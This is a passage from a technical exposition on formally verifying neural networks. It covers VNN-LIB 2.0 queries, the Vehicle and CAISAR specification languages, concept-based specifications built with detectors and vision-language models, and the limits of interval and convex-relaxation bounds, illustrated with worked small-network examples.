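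Another repair keeps every answer but guarantees only the confident ones. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \text{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x').$$

Here $\text{conf}$ is the highest probability after the *softmax* function, which replaces each score $z_i$ with $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ so that the results sum to 1. The confidence is close to one half near a boundary between two classes, so the guarantee does not cover inputs there.

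This makes the property depend on how the network scales its scores, so how much a proof tells us depends on how reliable the confidence scores are. The large-or-small classifier's confidence peaks at about 0.73, so for $\kappa = 0.75$ it satisfies the formula only because no input is covered. Multiplying both scores by ten changes no predictions, but the property then fails for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the classifier calls 0.56 large with 77% confidence and calls 0.46 small.

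Softmax also causes a technical problem because it is not piecewise linear. Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation whose error, for $n$ classes, is at most $(n-2)/(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2 + 2\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number the user chooses. The first term is zero for two classes and 0.5 for ten, so with ten classes a guarantee at 90% confidence would require a proof at 40% or below in the approximate network. The method is therefore much better suited to yes-or-no decisions than to image recognition.

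They tested it on networks with up to 50 hidden units, trained on four public datasets. For a network trained on a German credit dataset, the solver found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. It also proved that the network was fair with respect to gender and age at a threshold of 0.5. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which concern the risk that criminal defendants reoffend, the solver found pairs that differed in ethnicity and received different classes even at 99% confidence. It proved fairness only at 99.9%, after nearly three hours, so the guarantee covers only defendants about whom the network is almost certain.

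A specification can limit the change in the scores instead of requiring the class to stay the same. The formula becomes $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \delta \Rightarrow \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le \varepsilon$, which ordinary continuous networks can satisfy. A small change in the input may still flip the label, which is often what people act on.

### A property becomes a search

Verifiers do not receive these formulas as they stand. They look for a counterexample, so the property must be negated:

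$$\forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))\bigr) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \exists x\,\bigl(P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x))\bigr).$$

If the solver finds such an $x$, it answers "satisfiable" and returns the counterexample. If it shows that there is none, it answers "unsatisfiable", and the property is proved. For the example network and the property "$y$ is at most 1.5", the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 looks like this, after a line that states the version of the language:

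```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The last line describes a violation of the property. For ACAS Xu's Property 3, the query would contain the limits on the five inputs and then $y_1 \le y_2$, $y_1 \le y_3$, $y_1 \le y_4$ and $y_1 \le y_5$, which together mean that the network advises "clear of conflict". A robustness query for a ten-class network joins the output conditions with "or" instead, because any of the nine other classes might score higher than the correct one.

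The reversal can lead to mistakes. If someone accidentally swaps the limits on $X$, so that it must be at least 1 and at most −1, no input qualifies. The solver then correctly returns "unsatisfiable", the same result it would return after a real proof.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

VNN-LIB became the common query language through VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0*, published in May 2026 by four of the new standard's developers, finds four faults in version 1.0.

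VNN-LIB 1.0 has no formal syntax, and solvers have adopted incompatible variants of it. Descriptions of the language also differ. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes its specifications as conjunctions of linear constraints, while *VNN-LIB 2.0* keeps the connectives of version 1.0 and has both "and" and "or".

It also has little expressive power. Each query could include only one network, so users had to merge several copies into a single ONNX file to check a hyperproperty. The solver could not detect that the copies were identical or reuse bounds from one for another. The merged file also differed from the deployed one.

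Version 1.0 also has no types, so a user cannot specify whether the solver should calculate with real numbers or with the rounded numbers the actual program uses. This difference can make a proof unsound. Version 1.0 has no semantics either, so nobody can prove that a solver checks the property a query expresses.

The *network theory* in version 2.0 requires a model format to define its number types, how it represents arrays and models, and how to refer to values inside a model. The format must also define what these mean, including the function each model computes and how addition, multiplication and comparison behave. A new release of ONNX then requires a new set of definitions but no new query language. The authors checked the network theory's definitions for consistency in Agda, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

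Nobody has yet supplied all the missing definitions for ONNX itself. A working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of a safety-related subset, but it had not announced a release date when the paper appeared. The new semantics is rigorous only if someone completes that work.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query. This one asks whether the example network ever treats $x$ and $-x$ differently:

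```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (== U[0] (- X[0])))
(assert (!= V[0] Y[0]))
```

The line `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same file, so the solver can reuse results about one for the other. A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. `declare-hidden` names a value inside the network. Every input and output has a number type, such as `float32`. The type `real`, used above, explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding.

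VNN-LIB assertions contain no quantifiers, and a query only checks whether a suitable input exists, so users must still negate "for all" by hand. The outputs of the example network fill the interval from 0 to 1, which means that for every $y$ in the interval there is an $x$ with $f(x) = y$. A VNN-LIB query cannot state this directly because it has no direct way to put "for every" in front of "there is". Bollig's logic can, and he shows that an algorithm can decide any such sentence for ReLU networks. VNN-LIB also cannot express probabilities, such as "at least 99% of inputs keep their label", or derivatives of the network, though its authors have received a proposal to add derivatives.

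By May 2026, several solver teams had committed to supporting VNN-LIB 2.0, and the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 planned to include benchmarks written in it. Solvers may support only part of the language, so a valid query may not run on every solver.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB is a format for solvers, and few people would want to write a long specification in it. Vehicle and CAISAR are languages for people, with compilers that produce the queries. In Vehicle, the bound on the example network reads almost like the mathematics:

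```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x . -1 <= x ! 0 <= 1 => f x ! 0 <= 1.5
```

With *Vehicle* (2024), engineers don't have to negate their requirements. The size of each array is part of its type, so the compiler rejects a specification that feeds a five-number input to a four-input network before any solver starts. Engineers can also write requirements in the units of the problem. In the paper's car controller example, the safety condition is in metres, and a separate function in the specification converts metres to the scaled numbers that the network receives. This makes the conversion part of the formula, whereas it is often left to the engineer's judgement.

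Vehicle turns one specification into a training objective, queries for a verifier, and a statement that a proof assistant can use in a proof about the whole system. An earlier *Vehicle* paper (2022) treats the network as a black box with a name and a type, and acknowledges that it specifies properties over rational numbers while networks use floating-point numbers. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the proof-assistant output to whichever proof assistant the user prefers.

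CAISAR builds on WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Its specifications can use both "for all" and "there exists", and can load several networks and a dataset by file name. It also handles support vector machines, another kind of classifier. One example requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 on every input between 0 and 1. Alberti and colleagues connect CAISAR to nine verifiers, including winners of VNN-COMP.

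Since most of those verifiers accept only one network, CAISAR edits the computation graphs. It can move part of the specification into the model, for example by joining two networks and adding a step that subtracts one output from the other. Existing solvers then need no changes, but they again check a merged file that nobody deploys, and the proof depends on the edits being correct. Queries in VNN-LIB 2.0 could make some of this editing unnecessary.

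Cordeiro and colleagues compare the two languages. They say Vehicle has richer types and a link to proofs about whole systems, while CAISAR can use far more solvers and can combine them. For an engineer checking whether two versions of a classifier agree, CAISAR looks like the more practical choice. Vehicle suits a controller when the proof about its network is part of a larger proof. In both languages, a variable must still stand for a number, an array or a label, so "the picture contains a stop sign" must be defined elsewhere.

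## Properties stated in human concepts

A formula about stop signs needs a term for "stop sign", and constraints on pixels cannot supply one. The usual solution is to train a separate detector for the concept, freeze its weights, and include it in the specification. The detector is a mathematical function, so a verifier can calculate with it as it does with the network under test. This gives the formula an exact meaning, but "stop sign" now means whatever the detector accepts, which may differ from what people call a stop sign.

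### A detector inside the formula

Xie and colleagues call such a detector a *specification network* and the approach *neuro-symbolic verification*. Let $f$ be the camera network that chooses among the four driving commands, and let $g$ be a detector that outputs "yes" or "no". The stop-sign property becomes

$$\{x_1 = x_2\} \quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2) \quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \Rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

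Both networks receive the same picture. The verifier searches for a picture on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs anything other than "decelerate". If no such picture exists, the property holds for every possible array of pixels, including arrays that no camera would produce. The proof does not cover pictures in which $g$ misses a stop sign.

The example network shows how a detector's errors can hide a violation. Suppose the rule is "if $x$ is far from zero, $y$ is at least 0.5", and people would call $x$ far from zero when $|x|$ is at least 0.6. Somebody trains a detector on positive inputs only, and it outputs "yes" exactly when $x \ge 0.6$. Deleting $h_2$ damages the network, leaving $y = h_1$. The damaged network outputs 0 for $x = -0.8$, which breaks the rule. The verifier still proves the formula, because the detector never outputs "yes" for a negative number.

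A detector that accepts too many inputs causes false alarms, just as an input range that is too wide does. If the detector outputs "yes" from 0.4 upwards, the undamaged network violates the rule at $x = 0.45$, where the rule was not meant to apply.

Xie and colleagues suggest three sources for specification networks. Engineers can train their own, preferably with different data and a different architecture from the network under test. Researchers and companies can share them in public repositories. Regulators might provide reference detectors, for instance to guarantee minimum standards in safety-critical uses.

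The experiments used handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with very small networks. The traffic-sign pictures had 16 by 16 pixels, the classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 units, and the detectors had three hidden layers of 5 units. The property was "if the detector finds class $c$, the classifier outputs $c$". On the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every run except one, which timed out. On the traffic signs, it proved the property for every classifier.

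That second result is weaker than it sounds. Xie and colleagues believe the detectors did not recognise their signs at such a low resolution, so the "if" part was never true and the property held vacuously. Checking separately whether any picture makes $g$ output "yes" would detect this.

A specification can also use a detector to express "the sort of picture this network was built for". Xie and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and tends to do so badly when the input is unfamiliar. Their formula requires the property only where the input and its reproduction are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The paper reports that this made the counterexamples on digits much more meaningful. Without the autoencoder, they were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data.

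### Reading the concept from the network's own layers

The camera network of a real car is too large to analyse starting from the pixels, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, start near the output. They studied a network developed by Audi that turns camera images into the car's next waypoint and orientation. One property they wanted to verify was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

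Their detector, an *input property characteriser*, doesn't look at the image. It reads the values of the units in one of the network's late layers. The method works as follows:

1. People label training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. Engineers train a small classifier $h$ on the late-layer values until it labels every training image correctly.
3. They record the range of values that each late-layer unit takes on the training images. These ranges form a box $S$.
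4. A solver looks for a vector in $S$ for which $h$ outputs 1 and the remaining layers steer far to the left.

If the solver finds none, the property holds for every image that $h$ accepts and whose late-layer values fall in the box $S$. Skipping the early layers is sound because every image produces some vector at the late layer, and the solver checks all the vectors in the box. But the guarantee doesn't cover images whose values fall outside the box. If a unit ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, a new image may push it to 0.9. The car therefore needs a monitor that checks the values while it drives and warns when they leave the box.

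Separate ranges were often too loose, as intervals were for the example network. Cheng and colleagues then also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units, which keeps some of the relations between them.

With this method they proved, conditionally, that the network does not steer far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight on there, and they suspected the problem was in the network itself. For some other concepts, the method failed earlier, at the characteriser. The characteriser for "there is traffic in the adjacent lane" performed about as well as random guessing. A network that only has to output a waypoint tends to discard information it doesn't need, so its late layers may not contain the concept.

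Everything above assumes that $h$ classifies every image correctly, including those outside the training set. Cheng and colleagues also consider the case where it does not. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and $h$ fails to detect it, the guarantee holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided the network also behaves safely on the training images.

This number can make the method look better than it is, because $\gamma$ is a share of *all* images. Suppose 2% of images show right-hand bends and $h$ misses a quarter of them. The proof leaves out that quarter, but $\gamma$ is only 0.5%, so the guarantee is still 99.5%.

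Another problem is that the characteriser $h$, unlike a separate detector, depends on the same early layers as the steering output. If those layers map an image of a wet, glaring right-hand bend to the vector for a straight road, $h$ will miss the bend and the car will drive straight on. The proof cannot expose this failure because $h$ does not classify the image as a bend.

### Patterns of active units

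Activation patterns need no extra detector. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* mines a pattern for each class. For each hidden ReLU, it computes the fraction of the class's training images that activate the unit. The pattern fixes the unit as active if this fraction is at least $\delta$, fixes it as inactive if the fraction is at most $1 - \delta$, and otherwise leaves it free. The pattern defines a region consisting of all inputs that put the fixed units in the required states.

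The paper's case against ordinary robustness regions is based on distances between images. For one test image of the digit 1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the nearest training image is 0.53 away, measured as the largest change to any pixel. But an image only 0.2 away from that training image gets the label 8, so no robust neighbourhood around the training image can reach the test image. In every class, even the two most similar images are further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues later checked the whole MNIST dataset and found that neighbourhoods of radius 0.2 covered no test images.

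Patterns do better, but the results depend heavily on $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the pattern for the digit 1 covers 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, but the region is so large that the verifier found counterexamples in it. With $\delta = 0.99$, the pattern covers 959 of the images, or 84%, and the verifier proved that the network labels every input in the region as 1. With $\delta = 0.9$, it covers only 126 images. Coverage at $\delta = 0.99$ is highest for the digit 1 and ranges from 71% to 82% for the other digits.

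A useful set of patterns should also be unambiguous, meaning that no input follows the patterns of two classes. This requirement failed for every pair of digits at $\delta = 1$, but the paper proved that it holds for every pair at $\delta = 0.99$.

Many of the units this method fixes are unnecessary. Freeing a unit enlarges the region, so it can only make the proof harder. Geng and colleagues look for a *minimal* pattern, in which freeing any further unit would make the proof fail. Their most thorough algorithm frees one unit at a time, runs the verifier, and fixes the unit again if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. A faster algorithm frees random groups of units.

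Another algorithm uses adversarial examples, inputs built to fool the network. Suppose a proof holds for the pattern (on, off, free, on), and an adversarial example has the states (on, off, on, off). The two conflict only in the fourth unit. Freeing that unit would make the pattern match the adversarial example, so the unit must stay fixed.

On a network with 1,024 hidden units, the results for the digit 0 were:

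| Method | Units fixed | Calls to the verifier | Test images of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mining, $\delta = 0.99$ | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Freeing one unit at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Freeing random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Using adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The figure in the first row is lower than the 79% the earlier paper reported for the same digit. The size of the gain therefore depends somewhat on which baseline is used, but it is large with either.

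A pattern can still inherit mistakes from the network it comes from. In the earlier paper, the pattern for 9 at $\delta = 0.99$ also covers four test images of other digits. Proving that the network labels the whole region 9 would therefore prove that it mislabels those four. The paper says that such images are ambiguous to people too. That may well be true of a badly written 4, but a person would have to look at the images to check.

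### The embedding gap

Late-layer boxes and similar regions share a difficulty that is easiest to see with language. A sentence classifier first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the verifier proves properties of regions of embeddings. The *embedding gap* is the mismatch between such a region and a set of sentences with a shared meaning.

A hypothetical embedding maps each sentence to one number. "Are you a robot?" gets 0.50, its paraphrase "Am I talking to a person?" gets 0.80, and "What are your opening hours?" gets 0.55. A verifier proves that every value from 0.4 to 0.6 leads to the answer "I am an AI system". The proof is valid and covers infinitely many values, but it includes the question about opening hours along with the intended one, and leaves out the paraphrase.

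*NLP Verification* (2024) compares two ways of choosing the region of embedding space to verify. The geometric method uses a simple shape around the embedding of a known sentence. The semantic method builds the region from the embeddings of altered versions of the sentence. The paper finds that semantic regions do better, partly because their size is better chosen and their shape fits more precisely. Training on more sophisticated alterations also made the classifier easier to verify without making it generalise worse. The paper recommends that researchers measure the gap between the region and the sentences it is meant to represent, and report it alongside the proof.

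One such measurement is the test coverage of an activation pattern, which is the share of real 0s that fall inside the region. The other digits that fall inside also matter, because a region that holds every 0 and half the 6s is a poor definition of 0. For Audi's network, the equivalent figure would be how often the monitor raises a warning on ordinary roads.

### Vision-language models as the source of concepts

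Training a detector for each concept takes labelled data. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions, provide ready-made detectors. One such model, CLIP, maps images and text to vectors in the same space, so that the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP to define concepts for a *different* network, an image classifier called ResNet18. To get a direction for "metallic", they average CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then fit a linear map, plus a constant, from ResNet18's late-layer vectors to CLIP's image vectors. A typical specification is

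$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

which requires that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the mapped vector points more towards "wheels" than towards "ears". This is a demand that the network be right for the right reason.

The check takes the solver at most a few seconds per specification. Everything after the late layer is a single linear step, and comparing two directions with the same vector is also linear, because the vector's length cancels out.

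Mangal and colleagues found that the properties hold only in small regions. Of 11 boxes for "truck", two satisfied every specification, and each of those two contained a single point. They say that the verification is sound only relative to the concept map. To test the map, they counted how often real truck images satisfied rules like "wheels more than ears", and tried to prove only the rules that held on over 95% of the training images.

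The specification can miss a network's mistakes because it describes what the network has represented, and where that is wrong, the concepts are wrong too. In one example from the paper, CLIP correctly classifies a photograph of a plane, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. When the ResNet18 vector goes through the map, CLIP's classifier also labels it a ship.

Follow-up work suggests that such cases are common. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same kind of classifier and dataset to locate errors. They attributed about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, and 90% of those caused by adversarial inputs, to the layers that produce the late-layer vector. They now compare the concepts in a new image with those typical of correct and incorrect predictions, instead of attempting proofs. This comparison flags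 errors with about 80% accuracy.

Two papers from 2026 give the vision-language model a larger role, which changes what is guaranteed. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, the model writes a radiology-style report with a list of findings and a diagnosis. Software translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of clinical rules. A language model drafted the rules and clinicians corrected them. This can catch a diagnosis that the findings don't support. But if the model reports a shadow on the lung that isn't there, a diagnosis based on it can still pass the check.

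In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), the model writes the logical rule itself, and a separate image network scores how far each term applies. The output is a degree of truth for the given images, so "verify" in the title does not imply a guarantee about other images.

### Testing the detector

The main objection to all this work is that a proof is only as reliable as the detector it depends on. The standard reply is that researchers can test the detector separately, because whether a picture shows a stop sign is a narrower question than whether a car drives safely, and people can label pictures to test it.

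The reply is stronger than it first looks. Suppose a verifier has proved that $f$ decelerates whenever $g$ outputs "yes". Then whenever $f$ fails to slow down for a sign, $g$ must have missed that sign, and so

$$P(f \text{ fails} \mid \text{sign}) \;\le\; P(g \text{ misses} \mid \text{sign}).$$

If $g$ misses none of 3,000 stop-sign pictures drawn at random from the roads where the car will drive, its miss rate on those roads is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. By the proof, the same bound holds for $f$, whether or not the two networks make similar mistakes.

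For a single network, an engineer with 3,000 labelled pictures could have tested $f$ on them directly and skipped the proof. The proof is useful when one well-tested detector serves many networks, or every new version of the same one, so a regulator's reference detector would have a technical benefit as well as an administrative one.

The proof can still be hard to get after a good test score, because testing samples ordinary pictures, while the verifier searches all of pixel space for any point where $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ disagrees. Two separately trained networks will nearly always disagree somewhere, if only on noise, and the counterexamples on handwritten digits are consistent with this. Restricting the search with an autoencoder helps, but the autoencoder is another detector that needs testing. Taking the concept from the network's own layers makes agreement more likely, but the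 detector and the network can then share mistakes.

In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues (2026) accept that large models should assist with specifications but not be trusted to judge them. They warn that an error in turning perception into symbols can have the right format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. A component that reports "pedestrian" should therefore also report how certain it is and under what conditions its answer is reliable, and be able to report "unknown". When those conditions fail, Zheng and colleagues would hand control to a much simpler controller, such as an emergency brake, that engineers can prove safe within stated limits.

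## Abstracting values by sets, and what that prevents proving

A verifier has to prove a property by bounding numbers inside a network, whether the property concerns pixels, aircraft or a stop-sign detector. Interval bounds allow an output as high as 2 for the example network, although its true maximum is 1. Other shapes give exact bounds for that network, but every shape gives inexact bounds for some network. For some tasks, researchers have proved that no network that performs the task can be bounded exactly with a given shape.

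### Pushing a shape through the layers

Enclosing a network's values layer by layer, as the interval rules do, is an example of *abstract interpretation*, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs. The family of shapes a verifier may use to enclose the values is its *abstract domain*.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives the condition that makes this sound. For each step $g$ in the network, the verifier's rule $g^\#$ must satisfy $g(S) \subseteq g^\#(S)$ for every shape $S$ in the domain. A new domain therefore needs only two such rules, one for weighted sums and one for the ReLU.

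The interval rule for weighted sums can also be written compactly by giving each interval a centre $c$ and a radius $r$. A layer $Ax + b$ then produces the centre $Ac + b$ and the radius $|A|\,r$, where $|A|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A weight of −1 adds as much to the radius as a weight of +1, so opposite movements never cancel in the radius.

*Zonotopes* let them cancel. The verifier writes every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. If $x = e_1$, then $-x = -e_1$, and adding the two gives exactly 0. Weighted sums therefore lose nothing. A ReLU does, if its input $v$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. The verifier then encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines:

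$$\lambda v \;\le\; \max(v, 0) \;\le\; \lambda (v - l), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

It records the middle of the band and adds a new symbol for the position within it, which gives $\lambda v + \mu + \mu e_{\text{new}}$ with $\mu = -\lambda l / 2$. In the example network both ReLUs have inputs from −1 to 1, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\mu = \tfrac14$:

$$h_1 = \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_2, \qquad h_2 = -\tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_3, \qquad y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 e_2 + \tfrac14 e_3.$$

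The symbol $e_1$ cancels in the sum, and $y$ lies in [0, 1], which is the exact range. But the bounds on the hidden units are worse than before. The zonotope includes values of $h_1$ as low as −0.5, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

The *triangle relaxation* is tighter. It encloses the graph of the ReLU in the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle with the sides

$$\max(v,0) \ge 0, \qquad \max(v,0) \ge v, \qquad \max(v,0) \le \lambda(v - l).$$

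For the example network, the upper side gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. These bounds add up to 1, so $y$ is at most 1. Neither unit can be negative, so $y$ is at least 0, and the range is again exact. In a larger network, the verifier finds such bounds with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

This takes more computation. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, point out that the number of constraints on a unit can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. A method called DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as one called CROWN, takes less computation. It keeps the upper side of the triangle and only one of the two lower sides, so each unit has a single linear lower bound and a single linear upper bound. On the example network, this also gives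 [0, 1], whichever lower side the verifier keeps.

### Where tight shapes still fail

The larger of two numbers is a harder case. On the unit square, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both run from 0 to 1, a network can compute it as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0).$$

The true upper bound is 1. Intervals give 2, because they add the largest $x_2$ to the largest $x_1 - x_2$. The triangle relaxation sets $a = x_1 - x_2$, which runs from −1 to 1, and bounds the ReLU above by $(a+1)/2$. The resulting bound on the sum is $x_2 + (a+1)/2 = (x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). The ReLU returns 0 at that corner because $a$ is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.5 because it limits the ReLU's output using only $a$.

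A *multi-neuron relaxation* may use constraints that involve several quantities at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through this same network in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The constraint $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) \le 1 - x_2$ holds everywhere on the square, and adding it makes the upper bound exactly 1.

Multi-neuron relaxations also have a limit, which a small extension of the example network shows. Suppose another layer returns the smaller of $h_1$ and $h_2$, computed as $h_1 - \max(h_1 - h_2, 0)$. One of the two units is always 0, so the result is 0 for every $x$. The reachable pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ form an L, with edges from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1). A convex set that contains both ends of the L also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where the smaller number is 0.5. So if the verifier passes one convex set from each layer to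 the next, it cannot prove any upper bound below 0.5, no matter how many constraints describe the set. Including $x$ in the set does not help, because the point $x = 0$, $h_1 = h_2 = 0.5$ lies halfway between the reachable points for $x = 1$ and $x = -1$.

The rules give these ranges for the three small networks:

| What the verifier keeps | $\lvert x \rvert$ | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the unit square | $\min(h_1, h_2)$ |
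|---|---|---|---|
| (True range) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.5] |
| Triangle relaxation | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| The tightest convex set for each layer | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

### Intervals and three points

For intervals, Mirman and colleagues proved that no choice of network avoids these failures on a task with only three data points.

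In one example, the points −2 and 2 have negative labels and 0 has a positive label. Each point's region extends 1 in both directions, so neighbouring regions touch. The network $1 - |x|$ has the right sign throughout the interior of all three regions. But when a verifier starts from the interval $[-r, r]$, it bounds $|x|$ by $2r$, so it can prove a positive output only if $r$ is below 0.5. A different network can raise this limit, but the theorem shows that for any ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout, interval analysis fails to prove the right sign on some interval inside one of the touching regions.

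A rough explanation is that the output must rise and then fall as $x$ increases to get the signs right. Multiplying by a constant or applying a ReLU cannot turn a steadily rising quantity into one that rises and then falls, so the network has to add a rising quantity to a falling one somewhere. Interval arithmetic treats both as if they could be at their highest, or their lowest, at the same time. The output also has to pass through zero where two regions touch, so the tolerable error shrinks to zero as the interval grows towards that boundary.

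Mirman and colleagues use the theorem to explain a gap seen in practice. In 2021 the best networks classified over 95% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, but the best provably robust accuracy was about 60%. The theorem is probably too weak to explain that much, because it depends on the regions touching. A 2020 result, as Baader and colleagues restate it, is that for every continuous function and any chosen error $\varepsilon$, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within $\varepsilon$ of the function's true bounds on every box of inputs. A suitable network therefore exists if the three regions are separated by any fixed margin. The result doesn't establish whether training can find that network or whether it is small enough to use.

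For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result that holds even with such a margin. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and each label has to be proved correct only within a distance $\alpha$ of its point. With $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, interval analysis cannot prove all the labels correct for any network with one hidden layer. This threshold is 9 points for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 25 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

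This happens because slopes accumulate. Suppose the network builds its zigzag from left to right, starting with a ramp of slope 1 and adding a ramp of slope 2 or −2 at every turn, and the earlier ramps never switch off. After ten turns the true slope is still 1 or −1, because the ramps mostly cancel, but their absolute slopes add up to 21. An input interval of width 0.2 therefore gets an output interval of width 4.2, which is too wide to establish whether the output is positive. Facing some ramps the other way divides the accumulation between the two ends of the row, but the proof shows that one end still accumulates too much.

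### One ReLU at a time

Baader and colleagues ask a similar question about tighter shapes, namely which functions have at least one network that can be analyzed precisely. They call the analysis of a network *precise* if the verifier gets the exact lower and upper bounds on its output for every box of inputs.

Tighter shapes can handle more functions of a single variable. Intervals can handle every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but they fail on some convex functions, such as $|x|$. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also handle the convex ones. Multi-neuron relaxations can handle every piecewise linear function of one variable with a single layer of ReLUs.

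With two or more variables, the triangle relaxation fails on functions as simple as $\max(x_1, x_2)$. It cannot give precise bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function, whatever the network's size. The same is true of every *single-neuron* relaxation, which encloses each ReLU separately, because none is tighter than the triangle.

The calculation on the unit square shows most of the reason. The graph of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ folds along the whole diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. A network has finitely many ReLUs and therefore finitely many folds, so some point $(p, p)$ on the diagonal has no other fold nearby. On a small square around this point, reaching a distance $r$ in each direction, the true maximum is $p + r$, at the top corner, where the difference $a = x_1 - x_2$ is 0. A relaxation that describes the fold in terms of $a$ alone must use a convex region, and at $a = 0$ that region includes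 heights that the fold reaches only when $a$ is large. The bound at the corner is therefore too high, and for the simplest network it is $p + 2r$ instead of $p + r$.

Baader and colleagues find this surprising because the function never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it once, at the top corner of a box, gives its exact maximum on that box.

### One convex set per layer

Mao and colleagues proved a general theorem about the kind of failure seen with $\min(h_1, h_2)$. Split a network into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$. A verifier that works layer by layer can at best enclose the values of $f_1$ in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, and constraints from later layers cannot remove points from that hull. The final bounds are therefore never tighter than the range of $f_2$ over the whole hull. If $f_2$ reaches its highest or lowest value over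 the hull only at points that $f_1$ never produces, the bounds are too wide.

For every input region and every number $T$, they show that some network has bounds that are off by at least $T$. This is partly a matter of scale. If the small network returned 1,000 times the smaller of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the error of 0.5 would become 500. But they also show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large.

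A verifier could instead enclose several layers together. If it took the whole network at once, the convex hull of all input-output pairs would give exact bounds, but computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. Enclosing any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole is not enough, which the proof shows by inserting layers that do nothing. Suppose a verifier handles ten layers at a time, and we add twelve layers to the small network that copy $h_1$ and $h_2$. No block of ten then contains both the step that computes the pair from $x$ and the step that takes the smaller one, so the enclosure again includes (0.5, 0.5).

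Mao and colleagues call this the "universal convex barrier" and extend it to networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid. They also formalize their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. But this is a worst-case result. Engineers rarely build networks with long runs of copying layers, and the theorem does not show how often trained networks have this problem.

### Hard networks and hard functions

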